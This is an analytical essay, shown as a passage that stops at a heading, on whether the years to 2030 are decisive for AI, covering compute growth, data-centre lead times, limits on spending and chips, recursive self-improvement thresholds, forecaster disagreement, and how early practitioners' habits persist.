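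In June 2022 the most expensive AI cluster was Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with a reported cost of $200 million. Three years later it was xAI's Colossus, with over $7 billion of hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Britain, Germany and Japan were all traditional powers in supercomputing, but their early machines did little to keep them near the front. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that all three now play marginal roles in AI.

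But by this calculation, no year looks important while growth continues. If a developer's compute grows 2.2 times a year, more than half of it is always less than a year old. One year's hardware can make up a large share of the long-run total only if growth slows soon afterwards, as some people expect it to around 2030.

The calculation also measures the machines but not their influence. Suppose one developer has 20% more compute than its rival in 2026, and both multiply their compute by 2.2 each year. In 2030 the first still has 20% more, although its 2026 machines make up only 4% of its total. An early lead would last in this way if the compute each developer added depended on how much it already had, for instance because more compute brought in more revenue to buy chips.

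So far, growth hasn't been that regular. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* now puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If both rates continued, Anthropic would catch up a little over three years after 2025.

### Whether early builders keep an advantage

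Sites give early builders a better chance of a lasting lead than chips do. OpenAI had access to 0.2 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, so its early capacity was about a tenth of the later total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million over the same period, so the early share was only about 6%. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so an old site with a good power supply keeps more of its value than the machines inside it.

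A lead in site size can disappear quickly, but room to expand can help an owner regain it. Since August 2024, Epoch AI has tracked which site has the most computing capacity. In the first 21 months, the leader changed seven times among five sites, each with a different owner. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, took the lead three times because Amazon kept adding to it.

Contracts reserve capacity further ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity, to be supplied over several years. These agreements partly determine who will have compute in the late 2020s, but companies can change their plans. OpenAI withdrew from an expansion of its site at Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user.

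Permits may matter more, because local governments can stop issuing them. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown has banned future data centres and that a planned site in Michigan faces local opposition. If such bans spread, sites that already have permits will become more valuable, and their owners will face fewer competitors for the local power supply.

In general, a head start in building lasts about as long as a rival needs to catch up. If anyone with enough money can build an equally good site in two years, the first company gets a two-year advantage. The advantage lasts for decades only if later companies can't get land, power or permission at a reasonable price. That is a plausible danger in some places, but companies have many places to build.

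Even then, the owner may gain more from renting out a data centre than from using it to develop AI. xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) was among the first to build on this scale, but Epoch AI thinks it probably ranked only fifth among developers in compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its first data centre and part of its second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The deal made building early very profitable for xAI, but gave the compute to a competitor.

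### Whether building has slowed

Spending by the big cloud companies has not slowed. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. That is also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. Epoch AI estimates that the big cloud companies' capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026.

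Google, Meta and Amazon are finding it harder to pay for their investments. Together they had $36.4 billion left over after investing in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. But they can still borrow, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance probably won't be the first thing to stop developers from getting more compute.

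More money doesn't buy proportionally more computing power when parts are scarce. Amazon raised its spending plan for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, citing the rising cost of memory. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of the components in AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. By May 2026, the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Long lead times should raise prices, since suppliers who can't quickly produce more will charge more.

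The slowdown that Second and Ho describe is not yet clearly visible in the amount of compute. Their growth rate of 2.2 times a year came from OpenAI's annual spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's later figures, that spending has since grown faster, at about three times a year. Epoch AI also finds that new capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Growth has probably slowed a little further since then, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

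It is too soon to call the prediction wrong. A threefold rise is only about half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so by the paper's rule it should have added about six months to OpenAI's lead time. The leading developers can also grow for a while by taking a larger share of existing compute. Anthropic could rent the equivalent of 300,000 H100s from xAI without waiting for a new data centre, so quick rentals can be far larger than the table allows for. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would be using about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as factories and builders could add to the world's supply.

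Some Epoch AI researchers don't expect lead times to have a large effect this decade. The institute's report *AI in 2030* estimates that total capacity can keep growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year until 2030, although it lists shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

### Colossus and the 122 days

The best evidence that lead times can shrink is Colossus, the first data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. It opened in 2024 with about 100,000 chips. Second and Ho report that construction took 122 days, while projects of that size typically take about two years. At xAI's speed, a developer that wanted such a site by the end of 2030 could wait until the end of August 2030 to start, instead of the end of 2028.

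xAI didn't do two years' work in four months, though. It put the chips in an existing factory building, and because the local grid couldn't supply enough power, it relied on mobile generators, as Epoch AI notes. This let it use the chips before it had a full grid connection. Other developers can copy the method only where they can find a suitable building and generators, and where the authorities will let them run the generators.

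xAI did something similar with Colossus 2, which makes Colossus harder to dismiss as a special case. Epoch AI's records for Colossus 2 begin in February 2025, when the site had no working chips. By October it had the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, and by November 2026 it was the largest AI data centre. So at least one company can repeatedly build faster than the lead times in the table imply, and its competitors have a strong reason to learn how.

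Building data centres faster doesn't shorten the wait for a chip factory. xAI could fill its buildings quickly because TSMC had already spent years expanding the factories that made the chips. If every developer could build a data centre in four months, they would all compete for the same chips and memory, and their compute in 2030 would depend even more on what chipmakers had decided by 2026.

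## Whether limits on growth make the years to 2030 special

If companies have already made most of the decisions about the chip factories that will supply 2030, the growth of compute has a limit that money alone can't quickly remove. A popular argument starts from limits like this one and concludes that the years to about 2030 are special. It has four premises:

1. AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and research effort.
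2. That growth can't continue at its present rate much beyond 2030.
3. By then, either AI will sustain its own progress or progress will slow.
4. If AI does start to sustain its own progress, that will settle much of what follows.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), under the heading "this decade or bust". He thought AI was benefiting from gains that can come only once. Companies were increasing their spending on a model from millions of dollars to billions, chipmakers were redesigning their chips for AI, and many researchers were entering the field. He found it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027. 80,000 Hours makes a similar case with slightly later dates.

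### What would slow growth down

The compute available for training and running AI grows about threefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. TSMC's most advanced production lines used to make mostly phone chips, so the supply of AI chips could grow quickly by replacing them. AI chips now fill about half of that capacity. After one more doubling, their supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and each factory needs machines from ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks that even with ASML at full capacity, world chip output might rise by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also get 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow a little over 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3).

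At that rate, according to the guide, progress that used to take two years would probably take three to five. If the research workforce also grew more slowly, it might take five to seven. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and it can't grow tenfold many more times. The slowdown is only relative, though, because compute that grows by 50% a year still increases tenfold in less than six years.

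In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) expects funding to limit the growth of training compute before chip supply does. The largest training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024. Staying on trend would require a $140 billion system in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and a $770 billion system in 2030, which he considers implausible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as the amount a dollar buys, about 1.4 times a year.

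*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, finds no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. If the trend continues, the largest models in 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, in clusters costing about $200 billion. A single training run used only about 2.5% of the installed chips, so training runs can grow faster than the total chip supply for a while. The report disagrees with the other sources less than it seems to, because its forecast ends in the year when they expect growth to start running into limits.

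Revenue growth since Nesov wrote has weakened the case that money will limit AI's growth. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI companies now earn about $100 billion a year. Their revenue tripled in 2024, grew 4.7 times in 2025, and has grown at an annual rate of 5.5 times so far in 2026. At the 2024 rate, it would reach $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world economy, in about four years. At the latest rate, it would take less than three. But extrapolating another hundredfold rise assumes much of what the argument is supposed to show. In the comments on his post, Nesov suggested that a company selling something "mildly useful for everyone" might earn about $100 billion a year, like today's technology giants. The whole AI industry has only now reached roughly that level, so the next two years will be a better test of whether AI is worth much more.

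### How far progress depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the first premise a precise form. They measure progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a model can learn from a given amount of compute. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then in the long run

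growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, λ how much additional experiments speed up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. All three are constant in the model, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. Using OpenAI's forecasts of its spending, Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

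They checked one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers used their compute. The fit is good, but it is based on only two families, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

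Recent history fits less well, because horizons began doubling faster in 2024 without a matching speedup in compute growth. The likely reason is reinforcement learning, which used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so developers could increase it much faster than the total. 80,000 Hours says it now uses most training compute, so its growth will have to slow to that of compute as a whole. New methods can therefore speed up progress for a few years without faster compute growth, but each such boost may be temporary.

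The growth rate matters far more to these forecasts than the starting point. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), AI would be able to complete month-long tasks 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double, but only about seven months later if today's horizon were half as long.

### The chance per year

Nesov estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year, which amounts to about a 2,000-fold increase over the six years from 2022 to 2028. If growth then slows to a factor of 1.4 a year, the next 2,000-fold increase will take another 22 years, until about 2050.

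These figures don't show how much compute AGI needs. As a made-up example, suppose each 2,000-fold step has a 40% chance of reaching the threshold at which AI sustains its own progress. During the first step, the chance averages 40%/6, or 6.7% a year. The second step matters only if the first one fails, so its chance is 60% × 40%, or 24%, which averages 1.1% a year. AI is therefore about six times as likely to reach the threshold in a given year of the first step as in a given year of the second. Slower growth accounts for a factor of 3.7, and the rest comes from the chance that AI has already crossed the threshold during the first step.

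But four of the first six years are nearly over. If AI hasn't crossed the threshold yet, and each doubling of compute has the same chance of getting it there, it has a 16% chance of crossing in the two years to the end of 2028 and a 34% chance of crossing in the 22 years after that. Each of the next two years is still about five times as likely as a later one to be the year it happens, but the later years together are about twice as likely as the next two. So someone can accept the argument about limits and still expect AI to cross the threshold after 2028.

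The result also depends on algorithms. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as it has recently. Each step now means the growth in *effective* compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) over the first six years, and the first step stays at 6.7% a year. The table shows how the second step changes.

| Algorithmic progress after 2028 | Length of second step | Average chance per year |
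|---|---|---|
| Left out, as above | 22 years | 1.1% |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 22 years | 1.1% |
| Continues at threefold a year | 10 years | 2.4% |
| Rises to tenfold a year | 5 years | 4.5% |

In the third row, effective compute grows by a factor of 10.65 a year before 2028 and 4.2 a year after, a much gentler slowdown than the one from 3.55 to 1.4. In the last row, better algorithms more than make up for the missing compute, and the second step is shorter than the first.

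Epoch AI leans towards the second row, because the most useful algorithms have let researchers use more compute, and finding them seems to take compute too. However, one commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding compute and staff. Another argued that 1.4 times a year was too pessimistic even for compute. Nesov agreed that about 1.55 was plausible, which brings the end of the second step forward to 2045.

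### Whether AI can sustain its own progress

Nesov had another reason to expect a slowdown. He suspected that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do. In one paper he cites, trained models beat the originals when each had a single attempt at a problem, but the originals caught up after somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Results from 2026 make such a hard limit look unlikely. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI claimed in September that its best internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics. It is hard to believe the original models would have found those proofs in a few hundred attempts, though better pretraining may account for part of the improvement.

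Solving hard problems is still not the same as speeding up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. They show that even fully automated research can slow down if each new idea is much harder to find than the last. Their result contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

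In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. The estimate for the third factor is about 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

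Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Research productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same period to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high.

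This is the best available test of the third premise, but its result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The threshold of 15% assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%. The 9% would then be enough for AI to be sustaining its own acceleration already. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

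An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. 80,000 Hours reports that in Anthropic's staff surveys, the gain in coding speed rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The index rose by roughly a point a month over the longer period, and at that pace the surveys imply a gain of about 17% a point, just over the threshold. But if coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the other half, the implied gain is only about 5%. Whether the gain passes the threshold could therefore depend on what researchers do when they aren't coding and how much AI helps with it.

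### What developers report about their own research

AI companies have changed how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff pasting short snippets from chatbots in 2023 and agents writing entire files by 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, since agents can write a lot of unnecessary code.

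Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more informative. Its Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But the humans still did better in about a third of cases, and Anthropic designed the test and judged its own model.

Spending is harder to dismiss, because a company could use the money for something else. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and around $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are useful, although it also sells them and could be overspending on them.

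AI has achieved less impressive results in tests where it works alone. The Decoder describes a test that METR ran on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the already optimised program and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions.

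*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low-hanging fruit, and a later robot has to reach higher before it adds anything. A burst of improvements after a new model arrives is therefore weak evidence that the improvements will continue.

The third premise also leaves out some possibilities. AI might accelerate its own progress only for a while. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total compute needed falls by almost half, but further work on that stage then saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where researchers can easily check an improvement. Alternatively, AI might pay for its own growth without doing much research,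 because higher revenue buys more chips. People in the middle of a growth spurt might mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion, so it could still be unclear after 2030 which future had arrived.

In a note on the paper, two of its authors, both at METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration (METR, 2026).

### How forecasters disagree

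The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to automate coding between about 2027 and 2030. It expects AI to surpass human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later, according to 80,000 Hours. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, had AI automating coding in early 2027, which is earlier than most of the group's current range. The Metaculus forecasts that MacAskill cited in 2025 allow for much slower progress, with a 23% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2045.

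The 80,000 Hours guide finds that every group of experts it reviewed has shortened its estimates dramatically over the last few years. That trend alone doesn't justify shortening them again, because a forecaster who can predict which way she will revise should already have revised. Forecasts that underestimated progress are better evidence for shorter estimates. In August 2025 the guide's author expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 models had solved nearly all of the problems. Epoch AI had given proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which AI improved little with scaling.

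Both mistakes concern mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, so they are weaker evidence about work that nobody can mark as right or wrong. Epoch AI argues for much the same reason that researchers can't use scaling to predict when general intelligence will arrive. They can extrapolate progress on a benchmark only after AI has started to improve on it, and nobody knows whether the existing benchmarks include the tasks that will be hardest for AI.

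Time horizons are becoming less useful as a measure too. The best models have passed 16 hours, and METR can't write longer tasks fast enough to measure them properly. At 80% reliability, their horizon is still only about three hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. That looks roughly right for coding, though "substantial" is vague.

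Forecasts of acceleration vary widely. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor, without human help, by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could automate research without tripling its speed. Clark's company is trying to build such a system, so he has better information than the superforecasters but also a reason to be optimistic.

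The guide's probabilities allow a rough estimate of how much uncertainty the next few years will resolve. 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives within a few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. (The author says these can move by 25 points depending on the day.) The probability that such AI arrives before 2036 is therefore 70%, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If people learn by 2030 only whether it has arrived, there is a 60% chance that it hasn't, and the probability that it arrives before 2036 is then 50%. The variance is 0.25 in that case and zero if it has arrived, so the expected variance is 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. By this measure, the years to 2030 reduce the uncertainty by 29%.

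That is a large share for a few years, but more than two thirds remains. The share would be higher if people in 2030 could also tell whether AI was close, and 100% if they could tell for certain. The guide's claim that these years bring a "moment of truth" therefore depends heavily on whether a slowdown would be easy to interpret. It might not be, because growth could come in spurts.

### Whether crossing the threshold would settle the rest

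In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known reasons to doubt the fourth premise. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. They argue that adoption takes decades because companies have to reorganise, workers have to learn, and mistakes in areas such as medicine are dangerous. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. If AI follows this pattern, no single moment will separate the world before AGI from the world after it, and people will have many chances to correct early mistakes.

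Surveys of businesses are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three.

Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers to approve. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor joined members of the AI Futures Project in publishing a list of views they shared, including that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were deployed soon. If the remaining dispute is mainly about whether such a system is near, then Narayanan and Kapoor's argument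 is more a reason to think that AI won't reach the threshold by 2030 than an objection to the fourth premise.

Slow adoption also matters least inside AI companies. OpenAI's researchers took up agents within months, and they needed no regulator's permission. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow abilities. Offices and hospitals might then change slowly while one company's models rapidly pulled ahead of everyone else's. If that lead lasted, it could affect who holds power long before it affected most people's work.

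Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, makes a historical case for continuity. He finds that societies eventually absorbed each upheaval he reviews, from writing to the internet, through new rules and institutions. He would change his mind about AI if, for example, systems substantially improved their own training without human oversight, or if labour markets and laws were overwhelmed within months instead of adapting within years. These signs are worth watching, but a society can absorb a technology and still live with choices it made at the start. He says deterrence and treaties made nuclear weapons governable, but they did not undo the early choice of who would own them.

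The idea that AI will change society gradually also has pessimistic versions, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios treat the public as onlookers. People who feel threatened by a technology organise against it, as English textile workers did in 1811 and Hollywood writers did in their 2023 strike, which was partly over AI. He expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries. His criticism also applies to some extent to the argument from input limits, because its premises cover chips, money and researchers but not voters.

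So far the resistance has been small compared with the investment. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than eight times that amount in 2026 alone. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI, but thinks they could grow quickly if governments ignore their causes.

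He also argues that the biggest disruption may come from the *expectation* of very advanced AI. Beliefs about 2030 could be self-fulfilling, as when a bank fails because its customers expect it to. Investors who think the race ends around then have a reason to spend as much as they can beforehand, which would make growth faster before 2030 and the slowdown afterwards sharper. Governments and protesters who share this belief have a reason to act early. Decisions made before 2030 could then settle much about who owns AI and what rules govern it, even if AGI did not arrive until the 2040s.

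## Whether the first generation of practitioners shapes the field

The people making decisions about AI in the 2020s will also hire and teach many of the people who make later ones. If they pass on their habits, those habits could still affect AI after the decade's machines have worn out and its laws have changed.

Sociologists call this kind of persistence *imprinting*. Arthur Stinchcombe proposed in 1965 that organisations keep features from the time of their founding. *Historicizing Imprinting* restates this as the claim that some of these features survive growth, new managers and moves into new markets. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more generally in 2013. In their definition, quoted in *Imprinting Effects of Entrepreneurs in Family Owned Firms*, a person or organisation develops, during "a brief period of susceptibility", characteristics that reflect its surroundings,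 and keeps them even after those surroundings change a lot.

The effects of a company's first years can last for centuries, according to Marquis (2019) in *Theorizing Historical Processes*. But he also counts later transitions, such as selling shares to the public or changing the main business, as sensitive periods. A company's first years may therefore be only one of several times when it picks up lasting habits.

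This could happen in AI too. A student whose first course covers only transformers will find it easiest to build a career on them, and may later write the next course. People who already know software such as CUDA have a reason to stay with it, which adds to the hardware lottery. AI companies differ over whether to publish their methods, how long to test a model before releasing it and whether a safety team can delay the release, and new staff tend to treat the practices they find as normal. The earliest employees then write the interview questions and decide on promotions. Some leave to start their own companies, as Anthropic's founders did after working at OpenAI.

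*Imprinting through inheritance* used family trees of firms to study this last route. Conditions in the founding era strongly influenced how entrepreneurial the first generation of firms was, but had no influence on later generations, which took after the generation before them. If AI is similar, the late 2020s could affect a laboratory founded in 2045 only through the places where its founders had worked.

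### What doctors keep from their training

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because new American doctors train for several years in one hospital programme, called a residency, and later records show how they treat patients. Among 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, obstetricians who trained in the worst fifth of 107 residency programmes had a major complication rate of 13.6%, compared with 10.3% for those from the best fifth. Sorting programmes by their results guarantees some gap, but the rankings were similar across nine measures of complications.

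The best programmes may simply attract the best candidates. Adjusting for licensing exam scores made little difference to the rankings, which is some evidence against this, although an exam can't measure everything that makes a good obstetrician.

Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013), in *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, followed 1,864 new obstetricians through about two million births. On average, their complication rates fell by 0.18 percentage points with each year of practice. But at least 15 years later, the quarter who had done best in their first year were still significantly better than the quarter who had done worst. These lasting differences may not come from the doctors' training, though. Epstein and colleagues use first-year results as a rough measure of innate ability.

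Habits seem to fade faster than differences in skill. In *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training and Subsequent Expenditures*, Chen, Petterson and colleagues (2014) examined the 2011 bills of 2,851 primary care doctors who treated patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. After adjustment for differences in patients, doctors and the places where the doctors worked, those who had trained in high-spending regions spent 7% more per patient, or about $522 a year, than those who trained in low-spending ones.

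The spending gap was 29% among doctors within seven years of residency and not statistically significant among those 16 to 19 years out, according to George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014). The effect of training may fade over about 15 years, but the bills all come from one year, so they compare older doctors with younger ones rather than following the same doctors over time. The regions may instead have trained doctors in more similar ways in the early 1990s. The university also says that doctors keep their expensive habits when they move to lower-spending regions. Chen and colleagues' unadjusted figures support this only weakly, because the gap among doctors working in low-spending regions was $533 and not statistically significant.

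Doctors who move provide a better test, since they take their training with them and leave their old colleagues behind. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, compared cardiologists who started in the same region and then moved to different ones. Within a year, they changed their own practice by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for each point of difference between the old and new regions, and they did not change further after that. *Providers, Peers and Patients* finds that cardiologists in Sweden also adapted quickly when they changed hospitals, and that their new colleagues mattered about as much as the new facilities.

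A new workplace can change a doctor's judgement as well as her behaviour. In *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020) studied 2,714 doctors who had moved after residency and sat an exam about a decade later. Some questions tested whether they could recognise when the least intensive treatment was the right one. Among doctors with equal scores at the end of training, those working in regions where treatment was most intensive scored at about the 44th percentile on these questions, and those in the least intensive regions at about the 53rd.

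On this evidence, an AI researcher who changes companies will mostly adopt the new company's way of working within a year or so, and keep perhaps a quarter or a third of her old habits. Early norms would then last longer in companies than in the people who work there. But doctors who move encounter different habits only because regions differ. If every leading AI company tests its models in the same way, staff can move between them for decades without learning a different one.

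### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Senior researchers can also influence a field by discouraging others from entering it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared these scientists' narrow subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

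Relative to the comparison group, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield after the star's death, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, these newcomers had made up for the whole decline. They mostly came from other fields, worked on central problems and drew on different earlier research. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%.

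The stars had mostly not used their control of grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader while she was alive. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the leader's collaborators formed a close group or could limit access to funding and journals.

So leading scientists do keep a field on its existing course, but not permanently, and 8.6% is a modest change. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics than to most of biology, because an outsider with a new idea may need a billion dollars' worth of chips rather than the kind of grant a biologist could apply for. The leaders of AI could therefore have a stronger hold on their field than these biologists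 had, and many of them are young enough to keep it for decades.

### How growth dilutes habits or spreads them

If a field grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves, then

share who joined in the last t years = 1 − 1/(1 + g)ᵗ

At 25% annual growth, the field triples in five years (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05), so about two thirds of its members joined during that time. After ten years, the original members make up 11%. If 5% of members left each year while the field still grew at 25%, newcomers would make up about three quarters of it after five years.

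The first generation may still matter despite this, because newcomers have to learn from someone. Suppose everybody in the field today has a habit, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and a fifth of next year's members will be new. Each newcomer either copies a randomly chosen colleague, with the probability in the first column below, or starts without the habit.

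| Chance that a newcomer copies a colleague | Share with the habit after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, growth only dilutes the habit, while in the bottom row it spreads the habit from a few hundred people to many thousands. Which row is realistic probably depends on the growth rate. At 25% a year there are four experienced people for every newcomer, but if the field doubles every year there is only one, who may be too busy to teach. Newcomers then learn more from courses, written procedures and software, so whoever writes those has more influence than the average member of the first generation.

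OpenAI has grown much faster than 25% a year. Its staff grew tenfold between 2021 and early 2025, so at least nine in ten employees had joined within about four years. Any norm that survived from 2021 did so because people taught it or wrote it down.

### Where AI practitioners learn

AlexNet's creators worked at a university, but frontier models now cost so much to train that people can get practice at it only inside a few companies. American obstetricians trained in more than a hundred programmes, so one programme's bad habits could spread to only a small part of the profession. If five companies trained equal numbers of frontier researchers, a bad habit at one company would spread to a fifth of the researchers.

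Early members matter most in specialities that are still small. Far fewer people test AI systems for dangerous abilities or audit AI companies than build AI products. As with the Pólya urn, one more person with a particular approach changes the balance more when there are few others to copy. People entering AI safety now therefore have more influence over its methods, whether good or bad, than people entering ordinary software engineering have over theirs.

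Agents may change how the next generation learns, since they can do much of the routine coding that beginners used to practise on. Companies could respond by hiring fewer beginners. If that cut the field's growth from 25% to 5% a year, today's practitioners would still make up 78% of it after five years, instead of 33%. They would keep their influence for longer but have fewer people to pass their skills on to.

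### Losing skills by relying on AI

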